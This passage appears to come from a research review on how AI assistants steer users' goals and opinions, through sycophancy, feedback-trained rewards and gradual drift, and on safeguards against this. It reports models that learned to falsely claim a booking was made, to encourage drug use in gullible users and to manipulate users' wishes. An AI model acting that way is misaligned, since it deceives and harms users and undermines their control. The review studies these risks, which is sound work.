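The three-week study measured people who were still using the system, so it shows that an effect can last as long as use continues, but not what remains after someone stops. The goal-writing experiment included a follow-up two weeks after a single session, and the difference that lasted was that people were less attached to the goals the model had given them.

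### What might explain the different results

Writers' opinions moved towards those suggested by an autocomplete tool, but people given complete goals by a model felt little attachment to them. Perhaps people accept suggestions more readily when they work them into something of their own. The comparison between the writing tool and ordinary text supports this explanation for opinions, but the explanation remains untested for goals because Chi and colleagues had no group that wrote goals with help from slanted suggestions.

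Typing out a goal is not enough to make people feel they own it, since people who copied the model's goals still didn't. In the autocomplete experiments, participants chose what to keep and wrote much of the text themselves. If the explanation also holds for goals, people might feel that a half-suggested goal was fully theirs and act on it, so a sense of ownership would not protect them from being steered. The officer is in a similar position because she edited and approved every step of her report. A researcher could test this by giving people suggestions that lean towards, for example, career goals while they write their own plans for the year, then checking two weeks later which goals they had pursued.

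Personal aims may also be more stable than opinions on public questions. None of these experiments tested both with the same method. The autocomplete studies and the goal-writing study differ in the tool, the task and the outcome, so their results can't show which difference matters.

This explanation also can't account for the contrast between autocomplete and debate, since both sets of experiments measured opinions. Part of that contrast comes from the comparison groups. Jakesch and colleagues compared autocomplete users with people who had read no suggestions, while Jiang and colleagues compared debaters with people who had read an opposing statement. A debate also makes disagreement obvious, and people may resist an argument better when they recognise it as one.

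People in the debate study had also written down their view and their reasons beforehand, whereas Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions first because they thought that stating a view might commit people to it. If prior commitment kept the debaters' views steady, writing a brief could do the same for an operator, even if she never rereads it. But neither study varied whether people stated their view first, so this too is untested.

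The strength of the slant could matter as well. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, 86 per cent of the complete sentences the tool suggested supported its assigned side. In early trials, the model began to agree with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model on its assigned side. An ordinary assistant would probably have given way, as the debating chatbots did. The experiment did not test a weaker slant, so it can't show how much less a mild one would influence people.

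Glickman and Sharot provide some evidence that bias in an AI system can influence people even when nobody added it on purpose. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the images showed white men, well above their share of the profession in the United States or Britain. The researchers then asked 100 people to choose repeatedly which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. A second group saw abstract patterns instead, and its choices did not change significantly.

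The researchers had picked an occupation where they expected the generator to lean, but they hadn't told it to. An ordinary default lean can therefore influence a social judgement within one session, at least when it is as strong as this one. The experiment didn't test whether a default lean can influence what someone wants from her work.

Jakesch and colleagues argue that weak slants could still matter because people use the same assistants repeatedly. The three-week study is the best test of repeated use among these experiments, and it found mostly stable effects. But it compared assistants that agreed with people to different degrees, and none of them steered users towards a particular aim, so it can't show what would happen to the officer's goals if an assistant with a mild preference for growth helped her with every report for a year.

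## Whether assistants in use are rewarded for steering people

An assistant would keep a mild preference for growth only if its developer's training and testing didn't remove it. Developers judge assistants partly by how people react to them, using some reactions as the reward in training and others to help choose which version to release. If people react well to being steered, both training and release decisions favour assistants that steer. But developers can't tell from a good rating whether the user liked a reply because it agreed with them or because it changed what they wanted.

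### One week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors list Anthropic, Claude's developer, as their affiliation. They looked for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to false beliefs, or to value judgments or actions that are not the user's own.

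In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland (reality distortion). It could lead her to rank economic needs above wildlife, against her own values (value judgment distortion). Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she submits because she is short of time (action distortion).

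Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations where these distortions were unlikely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The percentages below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column is calculated from the number of conversations in each group.

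| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | about 0.5% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | about 0.05% | about 0.5% |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the assistant | about 0.02% | about 0.9% |

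The researchers compared the ratings with human labels, and over 95 per cent were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because random guesses would pass it 62 per cent of the time if the human labels were spread evenly. It also counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, although the study's main comparisons depend on the distinction between them. The first filter kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations, so the true rates may be slightly higher than reported.

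Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5 per cent in Anthropic's summary), about 1 per cent of those on business and finance, and under 1 per cent of those on software development. It was more common when users seemed vulnerable, for example in a personal crisis.

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for distortion to a doctor's influence over a patient, which does harm only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers to be in their interest. They therefore also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations, about one in ten of those flagged for reality distortion. They found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent, about one in fifty of those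 flagged for action distortion. They found no signs of actual value judgment distortion. They consider these figures a lower limit, since people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the assistant.

In most flagged conversations, the user had asked for what the assistant provided. In cases of reality distortion, the assistant usually confirmed what the user already suspected and rarely invented something outright. In cases involving value judgments, users asked whether they or other people were in the wrong, and the assistant gave a firm verdict. In cases involving actions, users asked what to write, and the assistant gave them a complete script. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their own judgment and Claude was going along with it, without pushing them in a particular direction.

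The charity's evaluation officer would probably not show up in these figures. Helping with a report for her board looks like ordinary work, and the study defines values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, so a new liking for charts or growth would not count. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a goal that shifted slightly with every report.

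### How users rated these conversations

The most relevant finding on reward comes from a second dataset of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which the user had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it can't be only that people rate personal conversations more generously.

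But nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. A user might give a thumbs-up to a ready-made message to an ex-partner because it was well written, but she might have been just as pleased if the assistant had first asked what she wanted to say. Users who rate replies may also differ from those who don't.

Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. This is partly a matter of definition, because regret was one of the signs, and users who say they regret what the assistant led them to do are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer that trains on ratings will therefore miss the harm if users rate the interaction before they regret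 it, or if they never regret it.

A preference model usually converts raw ratings into reward, and it may not reproduce their bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of different sizes. Larger samples should show more clearly which replies the model favours.

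The preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies much. The share of such replies among those it selected stayed close to the starting rate at every sample size. If half the replies to a prompt were disempowering, a model that always ranked them lowest would select one from a set of four only 6 per cent of the time, while a model that always ranked them highest would select one 94 per cent of the time.

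This weakens the claim that training rewards such replies, at least for one company's preference model. But the prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes classified two with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The result also implies that training would not remove the behaviour from an assistant that already tends to give such replies.

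### Why the flagged share rose in 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, so the new models may have contributed. But the rise took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once.

People also talked more about high-risk topics, though the share rose within those topics too. They may have become more willing to reveal personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models alone could also raise the share. Suppose that 60 of 100 rated conversations are complaints about basic failures and 2 are flagged. If better models halve the complaints, the same 2 flagged conversations make up 2.9 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent, without any increase in steering. Sharma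 and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart. Anthropic adds that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it less likely that the share rose simply because assistants became more flattering.

All of this evidence comes from one company studying its own product, with its own models as judges. The researchers published their prompts so that others could repeat the analysis, but outsiders would need access to similar conversations. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary on chatbots and mental health, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe developers' work on these problems as uneven, largely led by the developers themselves and only partly transparent.

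### Advice that takes the user's side

With an experiment, researchers can compare how similar people react to different replies, which they can't do with the rating data. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. On average, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still approved in 51 per cent of cases.

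In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming version were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

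Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, gave similar results. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they could shift someone's intentions by leaving things out, much as the founder's assistant did when it rarely mentioned ways to make one bakery profitable.

The experiments had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of each difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. People may rate a chatbot lower for criticising them without rating it higher for flattering them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval, so a neutral comparison is hard to construct. Differences in the comparison groups may also help explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation did not affect how much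 people blamed the other person.

The experiments are still good evidence that people prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that objects, even when its agreement makes them less willing to repair a relationship. A company that chooses assistants for high ratings and return visits would tend to choose the one that agrees.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI says that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and says that changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may also have contributed.

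Ratings then influenced the decision to release. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the new version because users had responded well. Choosing between versions this way resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested.

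Users' reactions also helped to end the episode. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend after the release and changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night, before withdrawing the update. Users' reactions had been misleading in a small trial but became useful within days of the full release, perhaps because far more people were using the model and some complained in public.

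In its first statement, OpenAI said that it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that users like at first but later find annoying. But the theory of incentives suggests that a measure of satisfaction over months could also reward an assistant for making its users easier to satisfy, unless the developer checks whether users' standards have changed.

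In this case, user ratings probably helped make a widely used product more agreeable. OpenAI said the assistant validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Each of these behaviours strengthened something the user already felt, and OpenAI did not report whether they changed anyone's goals.

### Training on accepted suggestions

Thumbs-up ratings are rare because most people never press the button. In a coding tool, almost every suggestion provides feedback, because the programmer either uses it or doesn't. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, can retrain its models on this feedback within hours. This is the most direct training on users' decisions that any developer has described in detail.

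The behavior such training encourages depends on how the developer scores a rejected suggestion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gains 3 points when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 1 when she rejects it, and scores 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average, so the tool should make one only when p is above a quarter. It can raise its score by predicting her needs better, by suggesting nothing when acceptance is too uncertain, or by offering small, safe changes that nobody would reject.

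The model would also score more if the programmer came to write code the way it does. If she then accepted 50 per cent of its suggestions instead of 40, its average score per suggestion would rise from 0.6 points to 1. Training would encourage this only if it connected her later acceptances with the earlier suggestions that changed her habits. Replacing the model every few hours makes that connection harder to make, because the benefit mostly goes to a later version, as in context swapping. Replacement may not remove the effect entirely, since successive versions behave alike.

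Programming also has safeguards that advice lacks. Code has to run, so a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out the same day. Software development was among the topics where Sharma and colleagues found the least disempowerment potential. So training is most closely linked to users' decisions in an area where the known risk is low. If a developer trained a writing assistant in the same way on the suggestions the officer accepted, the officer would have no equivalent of a failed test to help her notice that a section on growth had changed the purpose of her report.

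### Models trained to please simulated users

Outside researchers cannot easily retrain a popular assistant on its users' reactions. The nearest substitute is a simulation by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained Meta model, talk to users played by other language models. They marked the conversations that pleased these users most as good examples and those that pleased them least as bad ones, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

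The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It learned to encourage simulated users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement, and to agree with even the most extreme views when they asked political questions. These are severe cases of sycophancy, in which the model went along with what users already wanted or believed.

In a third setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give poor ratings if the model admitted this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Sometimes it instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In those cases, it had learned to try to change what users wanted when it couldn't provide it, rather than to agree with them.

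An assistant could do the same to the officer. If it can't find the wages of the 14 trainees with missing records, it could say so, or it could suggest that boards care more about growth than about complete wage data. The second reply might please her more, even though she would have dropped a requirement for the assistant's convenience.

In a fourth setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. This is a small-scale example of the mechanism described by the theory of incentives. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic because they built in the assumption that users would enjoy the experience.

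The model learned to behave badly even when few users rewarded it. In the first setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users respond well to harmful encouragement and described them in their background information as, for instance, gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. Suppose harmful encouragement earns 1 point from the 2 per cent and nothing from the rest, and good advice does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice then earns 0.98 points on average, while telling the two groups apart earns 1. The gain is tiny, but it doesn't reduce the reward from other users, so training doesn't discourage the behaviour.

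The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in examples from standard safety training made little difference, even when they formed three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model talked users out of their plans instead, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change.

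The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code. Paid evaluators are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

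These models were small, and later ones are trained differently. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became too unstable to produce more harm. The experiments therefore show that the incentive can shape a language model's behaviour, but not how strong it is in products. The later rating data from Claude lend support to the assumption that some real users approve of replies that may be bad for them.

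### Rewarding agreement and rewarding change

Most of the evidence from real users concerns agreement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the same affirming replies changed people's intentions and got the chatbot better ratings. Participants may have liked being told they were right, and might have rated the chatbot just as highly if their intentions had stayed the same. If so, the change in intentions is a side effect of rewarding agreement.

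Rewarding an assistant for agreement and rewarding it for changing the user's goal can favour opposite replies. If the officer first wants a plain assessment, an assistant rewarded for agreement should help her write one. It would reinforce a preference for expansion once she had shown it, but the reward would not lead it to introduce one. The first suggestion of a section on growth would have to come from something else, such as a default lean in the training data. An assistant rewarded for changing her goal might suggest growth against her stated wishes, as the model in the booking task questioned a trip that the user had asked for. So far, only simulations have shown training produce this behaviour.

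A developer could look for the second kind of reward during an ordinary product trial. For the first few rounds of a task, some users would get an assistant that nudges them towards a particular aim, and others would get one that keeps to their instructions. Everyone would then rate the same later proposals from the same assistant. If the nudged group gave higher ratings, the earlier nudges would have created additional reward. The developer would still have to find out whether its training method, or its way of choosing between versions, could detect the difference.

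## Whether operators notice the drift and can undo it

A developer could learn from such a trial what its training rewards, but the trial wouldn't help an operator whose report has already begun to drift. She has to notice the drift herself and then undo it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that being in control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. The charity's evaluation officer intervened in every round, but she had trouble sensing the drift because each change was small and she had approved it.

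### What people notice in their own sessions

Kim and colleagues asked ten people who had planned a trip with a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they and the model had each contributed to shaping the goals and to carrying them out. The participants then looked through CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation and rated everything again.

Nine of the ten participants said the analysis showed them something they had missed. One was surprised by how many decisions the model had made without explicit instruction. Another agreed with the final plan but realised that the small decisions in it had come from the model. On average, participants lowered their rating of their own share of the execution by 1.8 points and raised the model's by 0.5. The average absolute change in their own rating was also 1.8 points, so nobody raised it. The new ratings are probably more accurate, because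 models did nearly all the execution in the public logs.

The ratings of goal-shaping matter more for drift, and they moved in both directions. Participants changed their rating of the model's influence on the goals by 1.6 points on average, but the average rating fell by only 0.4. The ten participants' decreases totalled 10 points and their increases totalled 6. The study suggests that people's impressions of an assistant's influence on their goals are unreliable, and that some people overrate it. It doesn't show that people generally overlook that influence.

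Ten participants are too few to establish much more. If nine in ten notice something new, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly all. These participants used AI tools every week and were planning holidays, a familiar task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the displayed scores may have anchored the second ratings, though participants also referred to the specific requirements behind the scores. A larger study could show some people false scores and give others only the plain transcript, to test whether rereading alone has the same effect.

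A colleague might notice drift that the operator misses, though colleagues may disagree about whether it matters. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to judge how much two other students had relied on an assistant for an assignment. Reading the raw conversations took a long time or drew attention mainly to the opening turns, so it is a poor way to find a change that builds up later. With CoTrace's analysis, the evaluators revised three of their four estimates. They still disagreed completely about what one student's reliance meant for the mark, with one evaluator giving the work 0 and the other leaving it at 100.

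### How correcting an assistant affects trust in it

An operator's trust in an assistant affects how closely she checks its next proposal. Correcting many faults could make her too suspicious, but being in charge could also make her too relaxed.

In an experiment reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether or not it improved. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended that work with three experiments in which the system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

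In the first of these experiments, 107 people checked 90 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. Some only reported whether each result was right, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew the boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse. According to the paper's abstract, they also trusted it less, but the difference in trust was not significant in this experiment. Two of the experiment's four groups came from the 2020 study, so its results are not independent of that study's.

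The researchers falsely told some participants that the system learned from their corrections between rounds. Those participants still agreed slightly (4.7 on a seven-point scale) that the system used their feedback correctly. Apparently people can correct a system for three rounds without noticing that their corrections have no effect.

The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system named the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had contributed most to its decision. Participants thought the system became more accurate from round to round, although it didn't. This happened even in the group that gave no feedback and had no reason to expect improvement.

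Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants were adjusting their own idea of the task to match the system's reasoning. The text task has no single correct list of the five most relevant words, so a person can come to accept the system's list, whereas it is plainly wrong to mark a tree as a face in the image task. But the text task also gave reasons for each result and the image task didn't, and nobody varied these features separately.

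How much space a report should give to growth is a matter of taste, like word choice, rather than a matter of fact, like the location of a face. If the officer finds by round fifteen that the drafts need fewer corrections, the assistant may have learned her taste, or her taste may have shifted toward what the assistant writes. To check, she could take a page from round two and a page from round fifteen, remove the dates, and mark both against the same standard. If the early page now seems worse than it did at the time, her standard has probably moved.

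### Writing the goal down and going back to it

In the small model of the loop, only r, the pull back to the original goal, keeps an operator's goal from moving all the way to the assistant's default lean. That pull requires a record of the original goal, which is more useful if she writes it before the assistant's work has moved her goal. With r = 0.05, rereading a brief she wrote when her goal was at 0 holds the goal at 1/7. If she writes the brief after a first draft has already moved her goal to 0.3, rereading it holds the goal at 0.4.

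A useful brief includes a requirement that a drifted report would fail. One example is "A board member who wants to close the training scheme should find the best evidence for doing so." The final pitch fails this requirement, but it fits "A clear report on the training scheme" as well as the first draft does.

She also has to compare the work with the brief, not with the previous version. By round twenty of the model, the work is about 0.28 away from the original goal but moves only 0.006 in that round, so comparing each draft with the last would reveal almost none of the drift.

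The effect of a periodic review depends on what the operator does when her goal and the brief disagree. The table uses b = 0.2, c = 0.5 and s = 0.05, with a review every twenty rounds instead of a constant pull. At each review she changes her goal but leaves the current draft unchanged.

| What the officer does at each review | What happens to her goal |
|---|---|
| No review | Moves to 1, and is halfway there after about 86 rounds |
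| Returns halfway to the brief | Ends up moving back and forth between 0.13 and 0.27 |
| Returns fully to the brief | Moves back and forth between 0 and 0.15 |
| Meets the brief in the middle and rewrites it to match | Moves to 1, and is halfway there after about 160 rounds |

Rewriting the brief at each review removes the fixed standard for judging the work, so the goal still drifts, at about half the rate it would with no review. An operator who revises her brief should therefore keep the first version and compare the work with it as well as with the current one.

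In the model, once the officer returns to her original goal, the report quickly moves back towards it too. A report at 0.28 falls to 0.21 in the next round and 0.19 in the one after, close to the small offset that partial corrections always leave. Real drafts may be harder to correct. When newer AI models took over an investment fund that an older one had steered off course, several continued in the wrong direction. The officer might do better to start again from the brief and copy over only the paragraphs that serve it.

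There is little direct evidence for these habits. Restating all the instructions improved language models' work on tasks given in pieces, but that experiment tested the assistant's memory, not the operator's. Everyone in the debate study wrote down their view, so the study can't show whether doing so helps preserve it.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

An operator can also decide what she wants before opening each proposal. For example, the officer might note the three points a section should make, then read the assistant's version. This should reduce anchoring, because she judges the draft against a view she formed before seeing it. If deciding first kept the parts she rejects from shifting her goal, the goal in the small model would take about 86 rounds to move halfway to the lean, instead of 44.

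Deciding before seeing an AI's answer can keep people from copying it, but doesn't stop earlier answers from gradually shaping their judgment. The people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment judged each array of faces before seeing the network's answer, and they still learned its bias.

Deciding first may be more useful as a measurement. Glickman and Sharot could detect the shift only because participants had recorded their own judgement each time. An operator who keeps her notes has the same kind of record and can compare what she wanted from a section in March with what she wanted in September. Deciding first adds to r only if she makes that comparison.

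### Tools that track goals through a conversation

Software can do some of this record-keeping. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat program that uses a language model to find the goals in a user's messages, combine them with earlier ones, and rate whether a reply confirms, ignores or contradicts each goal. Users can click a rating to see the reasons for it and the passages it relies on, or open a timeline of how the goals have changed.

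In the study, 20 people had 15 minutes to produce an article for two imaginary bosses. One boss wanted informal language, storytelling and rich imagery, and the other wanted formal language, research and plain facts. Ten people used OnGoal, and ten used an ordinary chat window that listed the same six goals. The OnGoal users reported less mental demand (2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9). When checking their answers after the task, they reviewed the conversation for 30 seconds at a time, compared with 17 seconds for the other group.

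OnGoal users were more satisfied that the replies met the goals, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1 for the others, who weren't shown the program's ratings. But the program rated the two groups about the same, counting 3.7 of the six goals as confirmed for OnGoal users and 3.8 for the others. Either the explanations helped people see successes they would have missed, or the displayed ratings made them easier to satisfy.

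Each reading has some support. One participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after seeing examples in the text. But OnGoal users were more confident when they agreed with the program (4.7) than when they disagreed (3.5), even though they scored the accuracy of its ratings at only 2.9 out of 5. Coscia and colleagues think that seeing the rating probably influenced people's answers. Explanations also led some users to revise their goals to fit the model's interpretation, and one participant described having to fight the model for what they wanted.

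A tracker can therefore become another source of drift. Its effect on r depends on where the list of goals comes from. If the officer writes the goals and locks them, which OnGoal allows, every rating reminds her of the original aim. If the program infers them from her latest messages, the list will shift towards expansion as she does, and the ratings will show no problem. The experiment couldn't test this difference, because the researchers had set the goals in advance and locked them for everyone.

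### Training people to watch their own judgement

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose teaching people a few reusable rules, an approach that psychologists call boosting. The rules apply at four moments, each with a cue and a response:

- Before starting, the user decides whether the system is to act as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. If the decision will have real consequences, she also plans to consult an independent source.
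- During the exchange, she asks for the strongest counterargument or for the answer in a different format, and notices whether her confidence changes.
- Over many exchanges, she treats signs of narrowing, such as rephrasing the same request again and again, as a reason to stop or to ask for alternatives.
- Before acting, she makes at least one independent check, and for high-stakes decisions she also waits for a minimum time.

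The paper doesn't report a test of this framework. The rules for use during the exchange would mostly strengthen individual corrections. The independent source and the delay are closer to r, because they bring in something the assistant's drafts haven't shaped.

Rules that depend on a warning sign are hard to apply because people may not notice the drift. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues themselves argue that drift is hard to notice because people grow more confident as it proceeds. The officer's work went smoothly and she never had to rephrase anything, so the warning sign would not have appeared. A rule tied to a definite event, such as "before anything goes to the board, someone who hasn't seen the drafts reads the brief and the report together", would have applied however she felt. General warnings that a writing tool was biased did not reduce its influence, which also favors a specific action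 over general alertness.

### What developers instruct assistants to do

Developers could help operators by having the assistant point out drift or avoid causing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a long statement of the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*, the constitution says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes another aim, to support "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

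These aims can lead to different replies. When the officer asks for a section on growth, an assistant would write it if it put her judgement first, but might ask whether the board wanted a case for expansion if it put her longer-term interests first. That question would help if she had lost sight of the assignment, but it would be a nuisance if she had discussed growth with the board that morning.

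A fixed rule wouldn't resolve this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has moved away from lists of rules, keeping rigid ones only for absolute prohibitions. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, which could train the model to put following the rule ahead of helping the person. An instruction to question the purpose of every report in round ten could fail the same way.

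OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), the company commits to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or undermining of human autonomy. It also promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind the models' behaviour. The commitment on manipulation most clearly covers people who set out to manipulate others. Nobody set out to manipulate the officer, so a company could fully honour that commitment while its assistant's default lean continued to influence her.

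Published instructions also reveal little about how assistants behave. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to write simulated user queries and grade assistants' replies on six behaviours relevant to human agency. It found low to moderate support for agency overall, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. This may be because an assistant that looks out for a user's interests also argues with her values more often, but the ranking alone can't confirm that.

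The benchmark appeared before Anthropic's new constitution, so it can't measure the constitution's effect. It also used models as users and judges. Its results suggest that support for agency does not consistently improve as models become more capable or better at following instructions, so developers would have to train and test for it directly. A test for drift would also need a record of what the user wanted at the start and conversations long enough for small proposals to accumulate.

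### What the safeguards cost

More consultation takes time and can increase the assistant's influence, which it is meant to control. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, making assistants write a message before each action lengthened conversations from 13.7 turns to 17.0 and raised the assistants' share of the requirements. Sessions with more requirements did not produce better work.

Some kinds of consultation should be less disruptive than others. "Shall I continue with growth or staffing?" introduces two new subjects, while "Your brief asks for an assessment. Does this section belong in it?" refers the officer to her own words and adds none. An assistant could ask the second kind of question only when a proposal goes beyond the brief, which would leave most rounds uninterrupted. Kim and colleagues didn't compare these forms of question, so the benefit is still a guess.

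Holding someone to a first brief creates a different problem, because the brief may have been wrong. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset those goals along the way. By their definition, an operator who can't abandon a bad plan has lost some control, even if the assistant carries out that plan perfectly. With a very large r, the officer would lose control in this way if her data showed in round eight that the board needed to hear about growth after all.

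Chin and colleagues also arrange goals in levels, with lower goals serving higher ones, which suggests a way to review changes without forbidding them. The officer can drop her rule against recommendations if recommendations help the board vote on good evidence. Changing the higher goal from informing the vote to winning it needs a stronger reason, and probably the board's agreement.

Her reason for the change is a better guide than its size. If she can name something about the trainees that she didn't know in round one, and can confirm it from a source other than the assistant, she has grounds to rewrite the brief. If all that has changed is that the growth section reads well, she should return to her original brief.
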